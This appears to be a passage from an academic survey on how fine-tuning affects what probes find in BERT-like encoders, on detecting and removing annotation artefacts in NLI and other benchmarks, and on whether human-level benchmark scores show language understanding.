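The strongest evidence of loss comes from Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*. They trained a linear probe on Conneau and colleagues' task of detecting swapped neighbouring words, where guessing scores 50%. On the top layer of BERT-base, the probe scored 83.2% before fine-tuning, 80.1% after fine-tuning on 1,000 MNLI examples, and 63.7% after fine-tuning on all of MNLI. After fine-tuning on 364,000 question pairs labelled by whether they mean the same thing, it scored only 54.1%.

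Fine-tuning on more data gives a model more varied examples and also updates its weights more times. To separate the two effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned on 7,000 MNLI examples for as many steps as one pass through the full dataset takes. The probe then scored 67.3%, close to the 65.8% it scored after one pass through the full dataset, so most of the drop in probe accuracy comes from the number of updates.

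Two differences help explain why these losses are so much larger than those Merchant and colleagues found. First, Merchant and colleagues' probes could use a mixture of all layers, and the loss of word order was much smaller in the lower layers (7.9 points at layer 7 and 2.0 at layer 2). Second, the loss depends on which property is probed. Shuffling the words of an MNLI pair often leaves a fine-tuned model's answer unchanged, so training on MNLI does little to preserve word order in the top layer. Fine-tuning on CoLA, which tests grammaticality, raised the score by 6.2 points.

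### Gains that depend on the sentence vector

A probe for a whole sentence needs one vector, usually either the vector of the marker token before the text or the average of all the token vectors. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, compared these two options in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They fine-tuned each model on CoLA, SST-2, SQuAD and RTE, a small NLI dataset. The table shows the change in accuracy on the swapped-word task, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

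| Fine-tuned on | BERT, marker | BERT, average | RoBERTa, marker | RoBERTa, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoLA | +4.73 | +1.45 | +5.35 | +1.74 |
| SST-2 | −4.63 | −3.24 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| RTE | −0.39 | −0.31 | +0.44 | −1.32 |
| SQuAD | −1.50 | −1.66 | −4.33 | −3.09 |

When the probe uses averaged vectors instead of the marker's vector, about two thirds of the word-order gain from fine-tuning on CoLA disappears. Someone who probed only the marker would miss this and conclude that CoLA had taught both models a good deal about word order. Fine-tuning on RTE has a similar effect on a task where the probe must detect whether two clauses are in reverse order. On that task, RoBERTa gains 3.27 points with the marker's vector and loses 0.48 with the average.

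Mosbach and colleagues attribute the gains to the marker's role in fine-tuning. The output layer uses only the marker's vector, so training moves information from the rest of the sentence into it. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on CoLA in this usual way spread the marker's attention in the last three layers over more tokens, while fine-tuning with averaged vectors changed that attention little. Much of what looks like new knowledge was probably already in the other tokens' vectors.

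The losses after SST-2 and SQuAD are more convincing because they appear with both kinds of vector. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the information is gone or has only taken a form that a linear probe can't use. When they put the pretrained word-prediction layer back on the fine-tuned encoders, BERT and RoBERTa both predicted hidden words worse than before fine-tuning. The decline was larger after SST-2 than after CoLA and came mostly from the last layers.

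### Question answering and coreference

Answering questions seems to require grammar more directly than judging film reviews does. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore expected fine-tuning on question answering to improve BERT's edge probing scores. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD, HotpotQA (whose questions draw on several paragraphs) and two multiple-choice datasets. They also fine-tuned it on versions of SQuAD and HotpotQA in which random noun phrases replaced the correct answers, and expected BERT to lose some of its grammar as a result. Their linear probe received the top layer's vectors joined to those of the first layer.

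| Encoder | Question answering, F1 | Semantic roles | Coreference | Part of speech | Named entities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | – | 81.1 | 81.2 | 96.1 | 93.0 |
| SQuAD | 81.9 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 94.3 | 90.9 |
| SQuAD, random answers | 7.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA, random answers | 12.5 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 92.0 | 86.2 |

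After fine-tuning on the real SQuAD, the edge-probing score for coreference was 81.2. Training on random answers instead cut question-answering F1 to 7.4, but lowered the coreference score only to 78.9. Ray Choudhury and colleagues took this contrast as a sign that edge probing misses changes in the encoder.

The comparison is less informative than it seems, because a model trained to return arbitrary noun phrases will answer questions badly even if its grammar is intact. The score of 7.4 therefore doesn't measure forgetting. Probe errors did rise after fine-tuning on SQuAD with random answers, from 3.9% to 8.3% for part of speech and from 7.0% to 13.2% for named entities.

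Coreference looks stable mainly because its score had little room to fall. The labels are so unbalanced that always answering "no" gets 78.33%. Pretrained BERT scored only 2.9 points higher, and training on random answers removed 2.3 of those points. The macro-F1, which is the equally weighted average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", fell from 59.3 to 48.8, and always answering "no" would give about 44. The probe was also weak. Merchant and colleagues' more flexible probe scored 95.7 on coreference in the same corpus, and 89.9 on the starting vectors alone.

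Ray Choudhury and colleagues then compared an encoder fine-tuned on Quoref, the dataset built around pronouns, with one they kept frozen while training only the output layer.

| | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoref, all questions (F1) | 10.23 | 69.53 |
| Quoref, without questions solvable by a shortcut (F1) | 6.76 | 38.38 |
| Coreference probe | 81.68 | 83.11 |

For the second row, they removed questions that could be answered with the sentence-and-type shortcut, and questions that either model could still answer when random strings replaced the pronouns. The fine-tuned model kept a large lead, so they argued that its encoder must have learned more about coreference and that the probe had failed to detect it.

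That inference is doubtful. The frozen encoder is pretrained BERT, so its output layer must predict answers from vectors that weren't trained for question answering. Freezing the encoder also reduced performance by 50% to 70% on the other question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, where far fewer questions need coreference. The 59-point gap on Quoref could therefore come mostly from learning to match questions to passages.

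To find out what the probe had missed, they split the coreference test items into easy and hard ones. Splitting by whether a rule that memorises training labels could solve an item didn't help: the encoder fine-tuned on Quoref gained 4.51 points on the easy items and 0.47 on the hard ones. They then split by label. The hard items were now the pairs that do refer to the same thing, about 22% of the data. On these the encoder gained 13.27 points over pretrained BERT, and on the rest it lost 1.22. Together:

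0.217 × 13.27 − 0.783 × 1.22 = 1.9 points

The overall score thus hides most of the change. It also hid a loss in the encoder trained on random SQuAD answers, which scored 14.68 points lower on the hard items and 1.1 points higher on the easy ones.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved BERT's encoding of coreference and that biased test data concealed the improvement. They are right about the concealment, but the improvement is less certain, because a probe that merely predicts "yes" more often will also gain on one label and lose on the other. Here the probe gained about three correct answers for every one it lost, which such a shift doesn't easily explain. But the probe's macro-F1 on pretrained BERT had a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, about as large as the whole improvement from 59.3 to 68.0. A balanced test set and a stronger probe would settle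 the question better.

The dataset explanation also doesn't overturn the view that ordinary fine-tuning changes little. On the other three tasks, only the encoders trained on random answers had large hidden losses. One of these lost 12.5 points on named entities that the memorising rule couldn't solve and 4.8 on the others. Encoders trained on real answers lost no more than 3.4 points on semantic roles, parts of speech or named entities. Grammar mostly survives fine-tuning, though there are real losses in the top layers for information that the task doesn't need. The shortcuts on MNLI are therefore better explained by encoders not using grammatical information than by their forgetting it, at least for semantic roles.

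### Which feature a model adopts

Surprisingly, a model may rely on a shortcut even when the grammar is available and gives the right answer more reliably. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-trained Models*, proposed that which feature a model uses depends on how easily it can extract each one and how many training examples separate them.

Their set-up has a target feature t, which always determines the label, and a shortcut feature s, which usually accompanies t. Training starts with examples that have both features, labelled 1, and examples that have neither, labelled 0. On these alone, the two features predict the label equally well. Lovering and colleagues then add counterexamples, which have s without t and so the label 0. The evidence against the shortcut is

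share of counterexamples = examples with s but not t / all training examples,

and the relative extractability of the target is

codelength of s / codelength of t.

Features that are easier to learn have shorter codelengths, so a ratio of the shortcut's codelength to the target's above 1 means that the target (t) is easier to extract than the shortcut (s). Testing a model on new examples with s but not t shows whether it has adopted the shortcut.

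They first trained a small recurrent network from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contains a 2. When the target was whether it contains a 1, both features were about equally easy to extract (ratio 1.26), and the network made no errors when counterexamples made up 0.1% of the data. When the target was whether the first number equals the last, the target was much harder to extract than the shortcut (ratio 0.001), and the network kept relying on the 2 even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

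They repeated the test with pretrained models that had to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In one dataset, the target is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut is that the noun just before the verb is singular.

| Sentence | Verb agrees (t) | Singular noun before verb (s) | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | yes | yes | grammatical |
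| The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. | no | no | ungrammatical |
| The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. | no | yes | ungrammatical |

A model that sees only sentences like the first two could learn either rule. The third is a counterexample, and only a model that has learned agreement will reject it. Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets of this kind. Besides agreement, the datasets covered words like "ever", which need a negation or similar context, and clauses with a missing object. Each had 2,000 training sentences, and the share of counterexamples ranged from 0% to 50%.

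BERT's codelengths for three of the agreement datasets show how much the ratio varies with the shortcut.

| Shortcut | Codelength of shortcut | Codelength of agreement | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sentence contains a particular opening word, such as "often" | 12 bits | 150 bits | 0.08 |
| The noun before the verb is singular | 77 bits | 93 bits | 0.83 |
| The verb agrees with the nearest noun | 305 bits | 113 bits | 2.70 |

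The hypothesis predicts that BERT will need many counterexamples to stop relying on the opening word, and few or none to stop relying on the nearest noun. This pattern held across the datasets. The rank correlation between the ratio and a model's average F1 over all shares of counterexamples was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. When the ratio was high, models learned the target even without counterexamples. The correlation was 0.14 for a recurrent network on GloVe vectors, which could learn only 11 of the 20 tasks.

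Lovering and colleagues did not freeze the encoder when they measured codelength, which complicates calling this a result about probing. Their measure reflects how quickly fine-tuning learns a feature in isolation, so it is less surprising that it predicts which feature fine-tuning learns when two compete. They also say they have not shown causation, which would require making a feature easier to extract and checking whether the model then adopts it sooner. The sentences come from templates with one shortcut each, whereas real datasets have many.

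Still, the account fits what happens on MNLI. Counterexamples to the overlap shortcut make up only 0.07% to 0.2% of the training data, depending on the counting method, and BERT stopped making the error on HANS once added pairs of the same kinds raised their share to several percent. A probe's F1 of 92.87 for semantic roles doesn't show which feature is easier to extract, because a probe can score high on a feature that takes many examples to learn. None of these studies measured the codelengths of word overlap and semantic roles on MNLI itself. Overlap is probably easier to extract, since a model can detect it by matching words without working out who did what.

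## Finding and removing artefacts in test data

Fine-tuning a model on MNLI does little to correct a shortcut that almost no training pair contradicts. Researchers can change the data or the training method, but first they need to find the artefacts. A hypothesis-only classifier gives one score for a whole dataset and doesn't identify the words or examples responsible for it.

### Testing every word

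Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, begin with a strict assumption. In a task that requires language understanding, they argue, the label should depend on how words combine, so no single word should carry any information about it. They therefore count every word that predicts the label as an artefact, and look for such words with a standard test of proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

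Here n is the number of examples with the word, p̂ is the share of those with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. With three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3. Suppose a word occurs in 200 hypotheses, of which 190 are contradictions. Then p̂ is 0.95, the denominator is √(0.222/200) = 0.033, and z is 18.5. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI and corrected for the number of tests, which puts the threshold for z at about 5.

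Unlike pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Gururangan and colleagues used to rank words, z takes account of how often a word occurs. Three invented words show the difference:

| Hypotheses with the word | Share that are contradictions | PMI, in bits | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 1.58 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 95% | 1.51 | 18.5 |
| 20,000 | 36% | 0.11 | 8.0 |

PMI ranks the word with three occurrences first, though its association with the label could be due to chance, and ranks the very common word last despite strong evidence of a slight bias. In SNLI, the words with the highest z values for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose that the premise doesn't mention.

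To test whether models pick up such weak cues, Gardner and colleagues gave a fine-tuned ALBERT model inputs of a single word. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The label's average probability was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

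Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. Suppose that, in a task with two labels, writers discard a share r of the examples that combine a certain word with label 0. Label 1 then makes up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples with that word, or 0.67 if r is 0.5. This share stays the same however large the dataset grows, while z keeps rising.

A high z is a reason to inspect a word, but it does not prove that the dataset is flawed, because some words should predict the label. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually positive because of what the word means. Gardner and colleagues accept this and say that whether to control for such a word depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to sort reviews should use it, but someone who wants to test whether a model understands how language expresses opinions has to control for it, since "amazing" can also occur in a negated or sarcastic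 sentence. They also concede that some strong predictors are not artefacts. In a task on whether a phrase attaches to a verb or a noun, "of" after "have" almost always attaches to the noun, because English grammar hardly allows anything else.

### Scoring single examples

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) turns V-information, the information that a given kind of model can extract, into a score for one example with input x and label y:

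PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y).

PVI stands for pointwise V-information. The model g was trained on the labels with an empty input, and g′ was trained on the labels with the real inputs. With three equally common labels, g gives the correct one a probability of 1/3, which is a surprisal (−log₂ of the probability) of 1.58 bits. If g′ gives it 0.9, PVI is 1.58 − 0.15 = 1.43 bits. If g′ gives it only 0.1, PVI is 1.58 − 3.32 = −1.74 bits, so g′ did worse with the input than g did without it. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023), which adapts the measure to models that learn from examples in a prompt, explains that average PVI can also be used to compare parts of a dataset.

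A high PVI shows that an example is easy for this kind of model, but not why. A researcher can look for artefacts by training g′ on the hypotheses alone. If an NLI pair still has a PVI of 1.43 bits, its hypothesis contains nearly all the information the model needs to predict the label.

### Why prompting without the premise is a weaker check

Training matters because artefacts are often specific to one dataset. A hypothesis-only classifier can learn from thousands of labelled hypotheses that short ones tend to be entailments. A general model given a prompt and no training examples cannot learn this, even if the cue is strong.

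In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used prompting to check 2,160 sentence pairs about Southeast Asian culture for artefacts. GPT-5.2 wrote the pairs and native speakers reviewed them. In one premise, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall. The hypothesis that he bought a bedding item is a contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. Without the premises, two prompted models with 27 billion weights had F1 scores of 21 to 29. Chomphooyod and colleagues note that this is below the 33.3 expected from guessing, and infer that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts.

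The low scores are weak evidence for that. With three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" has an average F1 of 16.7, so the prompted models may mostly have answered "neutral" because they had no premise. They also missed a cue in the length of the hypotheses. Chomphooyod and colleagues tried a rule that labels the longest hypotheses as entailments, the shortest as neutral and the rest as contradictions. On the harder part of the English data, this rule scored 54.0, while the prompted models scored 23 and 24. They attribute the rule's success to an excess of entailments there, but the gap still suggests that prompting missed something a trained classifier could use. A trained classifier is especially important for testing machine-written hypotheses, because Proebsting and Poliak found stronger cues in them than in human-written ones.

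### Editing examples

Researchers can edit examples to change the label while keeping most of the wording, instead of searching for artefacts. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,400 film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The table gives the accuracy of a recurrent network on original and revised reviews.

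| Training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

BERT was more robust on reviews. But when trained on the original SNLI pairs, it lost more than 30 points on pairs whose premises workers had rewritten to change the labels.

The network trained only on revised reviews did badly on the originals, so the edits don't simply remove artefacts. Suppose 80% of the original reviews with the word "horror" are negative. If workers reverse every label and leave the word in place, 80% of the revised reviews with "horror" are positive. Each set has a cue that misleads in the other, and only the combined set is balanced. A later analysis by Gardner and colleagues fits this account. They saw no difference in how strongly single words predicted the label between original film reviews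 and a set where every edit had reversed the label. In edited yes-or-no questions, where a typical word went with a changed label 43% of the time, nearly all the single-word cues disappeared. They recommend edits that change the label about half the time, though their proof depends on independence assumptions that they say human editors can't meet.

*Contrast sets* use the same kind of edit for testing only. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts edited test examples from ten datasets. One edit changed "once" to "before" in the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", reversing the order of the two events. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the original test sets.

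The study also measures *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors spread at random, gets both members of a pair right only 81% of the time, so some of the fall in consistency follows from arithmetic alone. Contrast sets can show only that a model lacks an ability, because a model that passes may still fail on edits that nobody thought of.

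Language models now make such edits easy to produce. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) had GPT-5-mini rewrite SNLI premises without changing the hypotheses. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" goes from entailed to contradicted when the rewritten premise puts the boys' trampoline indoors. Because each hypothesis now occurs with two labels, its wording alone no longer predicts the label. Further training on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones raised ELECTRA-small's consistency on the test pairs from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its SNLI accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the same procedure produced the test pairs, so part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-5-mini edits premises.

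### Filtering and collecting against a model

AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) extended, deletes examples that a simple classifier finds too easy. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) describes a version with these steps:

1. Compute a vector for every example with a frozen encoder such as RoBERTa.
2. Train a logistic regression on a random part of the data and let it predict the labels of the rest.
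3. Repeat this 20 times with different random parts.
4. For each example, divide the number of correct predictions by the number of predictions. Delete the example if the result is above 0.8, as it would be after 13 correct predictions out of 15 (0.87).

AFLite can remove artefacts that nobody has identified, but it assumes that an easy example must contain an artefact. Its logistic regression is a linear probe, and linear probes can recover a good deal of grammar and meaning from RoBERTa's vectors, so AFLite may delete an example because the encoder represents the relevant meaning well. Deleting examples to eliminate a single cue can also remove too much. Gardner and colleagues point out that nearly every SNLI hypothesis with "nobody" is a contradiction, so filtering could remove the word from the dataset almost entirely.

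Writers can also look for examples that a model gets wrong, as they did for ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests suggest that ANLI contains fewer cues than MNLI. But Gardner and colleagues wrote their contrast sets without using a model, because examples chosen to fool a model reflect the failures of that one model.

SEA-NLI used GPT-5.2 to rewrite premise-hypothesis pairs until a word-based classifier and DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, both got them wrong. Only 492 of 23,712 candidates passed in the first round. A rule based on word overlap scored 57.0 on the unfiltered data and 39.7 on the rewritten pairs, but a rule based on length rose from 51.0 to 54.0. The procedure therefore weakened one cue and left another. On the English version, three fine-tuned encoders scored 18 to 26 points lower on the rewritten pairs than on the ordinary ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 12 points lower.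 The encoders may have relied more on shortcuts than GPT-5.4 did, or they may make the same mistakes as DeBERTa.

### Pruning by named features

A researcher who chooses the features in advance knows what the filter removes. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues did this in *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026) for TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Each of its 790 questions has one true and one false answer. A logistic regression on six features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, identified the true answer with 68.9% accuracy without access to the question.

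To choose which pairs to delete, they compute

bᵢ = Σ_f |β_f| · |Δzᵢ,f|,

where β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f and Δzᵢ,f is the difference between the two answers of pair i, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. Suppose true answers generally contain more negations and are longer. If a pair's true answer has two standard deviations more negations but is shorter, and the weight for negation is 0.8, then bᵢ is 1.6 and length adds nothing. The procedure deletes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the classifier does little better than guessing. It then restores any deleted pairs that don't bring the problem back.

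Namjoo and colleagues' method left 476 pairs, on which the six features gave 52.2% accuracy. On the same number of pairs kept by AFLite, the features gave 58.1%. Namjoo and colleagues recognise that this comparison favours their method, because it uses the features the method targets.

A more informative test used linear classifiers trained on frozen vectors from nine encoders to tell true statements from false ones. A language model wrote 131 answer pairs in which the false answers had the surface features typical of true ones. With Llama 3.2 3B as the encoder, accuracy on these pairs was 26.7% after training on all of TruthfulQA and 45.0% after training on the pruned version. Training on a random selection of 476 pairs gave 24.2%, so the size of the training set doesn't explain the gain. The improvement was reliable for five of the nine encoders. On 131 naturally written pairs, pruning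 made no reliable difference for any encoder.

The pruned data may still contain cues outside the six features. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model chose the right answer on TruthfulQA 83% of the time without being given the question, though knowledge of the facts may account for part of that. The pruning also removes some legitimate examples, because negation is sometimes the right way to correct a misconception.

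### Training against a biased model

Product-of-experts training leaves the data alone. Researchers first train a biased model b on part of the input, such as the hypothesis. They then train the main model m through the combined prediction

p(y) = m(y) · b(y) / Σₖ m(k) · b(k),

where the sum runs over all labels. At test time they use m alone.

For the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping", the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. At the start of training, the main model gives each label 1/3, so the combined probability of contradiction is still 0.90. If contradiction is the correct label, the loss is 0.15 bits, compared with 1.58 for the main model alone, so the main model gains little by learning the cue. If entailment is correct, the loss is 4.3 bits, and the main model has to learn other features of the pair that indicate entailment.

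Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports a small effect on SNLI. Accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%, and agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Despite its title, the study reweights examples instead of multiplying probabilities. It gives an example less weight when the hypothesis-only classifier is confident, whether or not the classifier is right. This also reduces the weight of examples the classifier gets confidently wrong, which a true product of experts would emphasise.

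The change in agreement is also hard to interpret. The study gives the accuracy of its hypothesis-only classifier as both 57.7% and 45.8%, and only the lower figure is compatible with an agreement of 45.00%. Poliak and colleagues reached 69.0% with a hypothesis-only classifier, so this one has missed many of SNLI's cues, and agreement with it is a poor measure of how much a model relies on those cues. On 150 pairs with negation and high word overlap, the new model scored 82.7% and the ordinary one 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs.

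In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) weight each example by 1/P(y|h), the inverse of the probability of its label given the hypothesis. If 90 of 100 pairs with a certain cue are contradictions, 5 are entailments and 5 are neutral, each contradiction gets a weight of 1.11 and each of the other pairs gets a weight of 20. Each label then has a total weight of 100, so the cue no longer predicts the label.

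With the setting that best neutralised the cues in MNLI, accuracy on MNLI fell from 76.2% to 66.7%. It rose from 56.7% to 57.2% on SICK and from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI, two datasets for which people had labelled ready-made pairs. A model that stops using cues that work on MNLI should lose some accuracy there. But accuracy also fell from 66.2% to 62.2% on the hard pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The method therefore also kept the model from learning some useful things, perhaps because a few examples with very large weights dominated the training.

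### How far to balance

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that no amount of balancing can solve the problem. Suppose a training set has four examples, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the data pass Gardner and colleagues' test. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing word pairs as well would remove this cue, but it would also remove the only thing a model can learn from these four examples. In any dataset, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing could be useful.

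Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfectly balanced data would be desirable. People usually leave most of the context unsaid, and readers fill it in with defaults, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. These defaults are correlations that sometimes fail, so perfect balancing would remove them along with the artefacts. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let them decline to answer when the context is insufficient. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 a sentence in which a viewer says that, to their "great surprise", a film wasn't what they had expected. The surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant, but the model classified the sentence as positive with 99.99% confidence.

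They support the argument with the history of filtered benchmarks. Scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, each within a year or two. They attribute these gains to larger models finding subtler correlations, but the scores could also have risen because the models got better at the intended task.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's case against balancing is stronger for training data than for test data. A model can learn from pretraining that gifts make people happy, and balancing the test data doesn't remove that knowledge. Gardner and colleagues' distinction between building a useful system and testing its competence supports this. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations, and they recommend large test sets in place of large training sets. They also cite Eisenstein, who concluded that deciding which correlations are harmful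 requires domain knowledge. That favours removing named cues, as Namjoo and colleagues did, over removing whatever a classifier can easily solve. A test can still be answerable after known cues are removed, as the high scores on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's cue-free items show.

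## Whether high scores show language understanding

Removing known cues makes a test easier to trust, but inferring from a high score that a model understands language still takes several steps. In *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020), Schlangen notes that researchers usually leave the argument from scores to progress implicit. A rough version of that argument for GLUE, SQuAD or MNLI follows, with the main objection to each step.

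1. The model gives the benchmark's official answers at least as often as people do. Critics reply that people took the test under worse conditions.
2. The official answers are correct. But on many examples people disagree, and neither side is clearly wrong.
3. A model that answers the test examples correctly has the ability the benchmark is named after, such as inference or reading comprehension. Shortcuts, memorised test data and a narrow choice of tasks all count against this.
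4. The model finds its answers by using the information a competent reader would use. Researchers have edited that information and found that some models don't follow the change.
5. A system that does all this understands language. Some linguists object that no system can learn meaning from text alone.

### How people and models compare

GLUE has nine tasks. Two (SST-2 and CoLA) use single sentences, three concern how similar two texts are in meaning, and four, including MNLI and QNLI, are forms of natural language inference. The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores.

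Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated the human score in *Human vs. Muppet*. For each task, crowd workers read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test examples (145 for WNLI, a small set of pronoun puzzles), and the majority label counted as the human answer. The last two columns cover only examples on which all five workers agreed.

| Task | People | BERT-large | Best model, May 2019 | People, unanimous | BERT-large, unanimous |
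| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| MNLI, matched | 92.0 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| QQP, accuracy | 80.4 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 97.5 | 59.3 |
| Average of all nine | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 93.7 | 83.5 |

On QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT scored nine points higher than people. It had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers it was compared with had seen 20. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 pairs, its accuracy fell to 77.8%, below the human score. They also had trouble writing instructions that matched the official labels. Most of BERT's lead therefore seems to come from learning what the dataset counts as a match rather than from understanding the questions better. By contrast, on WNLI, which has 634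 training examples and no simple cues, no system at the time did better than always choosing the most common label.

The human baselines for SQuAD also have problems. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, report that workers for the first version were advised to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. The human score compares one worker's answer with the others', so a person has fewer reference answers to match than a model does. For SQuAD 2.0, workers had a minute per question, and a majority vote decided the human answer.

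Models passed the human score on the first SQuAD in 2018. On GLUE, the best model was still 3.2 points behind people in May 2019, but by April 2021 *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) described the leading systems as close to or above the human score on all nine tasks. By 2023, the human entry ranked 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0, and the best systems led people in exact match by 8.3 points on the first SQuAD and 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0.

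*SuperGLUE* (2019) was designed as a harder successor to GLUE, but models caught up with its human scores almost as quickly, and those scores are less reliable than GLUE's. On most tasks, people were scored on 100 examples and models on the full test set. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0 and the best of the leading models scored 92.4. The 95% margin of error on the human score is about 6 points, so the model's 3.4-point lead could be due to chance. Some official answers are also wrong. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true".

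Even so, humans no longer lead on ordinary inference pairs, which are now easy for large models. These models got nearly all of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's cue-free items right. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) likewise contrasts mathematical inference, where models still had room to improve, with inference in ordinary language. Models remain weak on pairs over which human annotators disagreed. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, stayed below 70% on such pairs from MNLI and SNLI.

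### When there is no single right answer

Annotators may disagree because some are careless, or because a sentence can be read in two ways. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found a way to tell these apart. They had about 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If everyone shared one judgement and differed only through noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. For each pair, they fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten held-out ratings.

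For most pairs, a single curve was enough to describe the ratings. For 20%, there was a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally predicted the held-out ratings better, which they wouldn't if the cluster were noise. People disagreed, for instance, over whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful. More context didn't reduce disagreement in a separate set of pairs, where the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when they read a whole paragraph first. Part of that increase may be carelessness, since longer texts are more tiring to judge.

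Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of 1,599 MNLI pairs and 1,514 SNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. In one pair, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label was entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The new annotators split 50 to 50 on another pair, about a person gliding with a parachute and "falling to safety".

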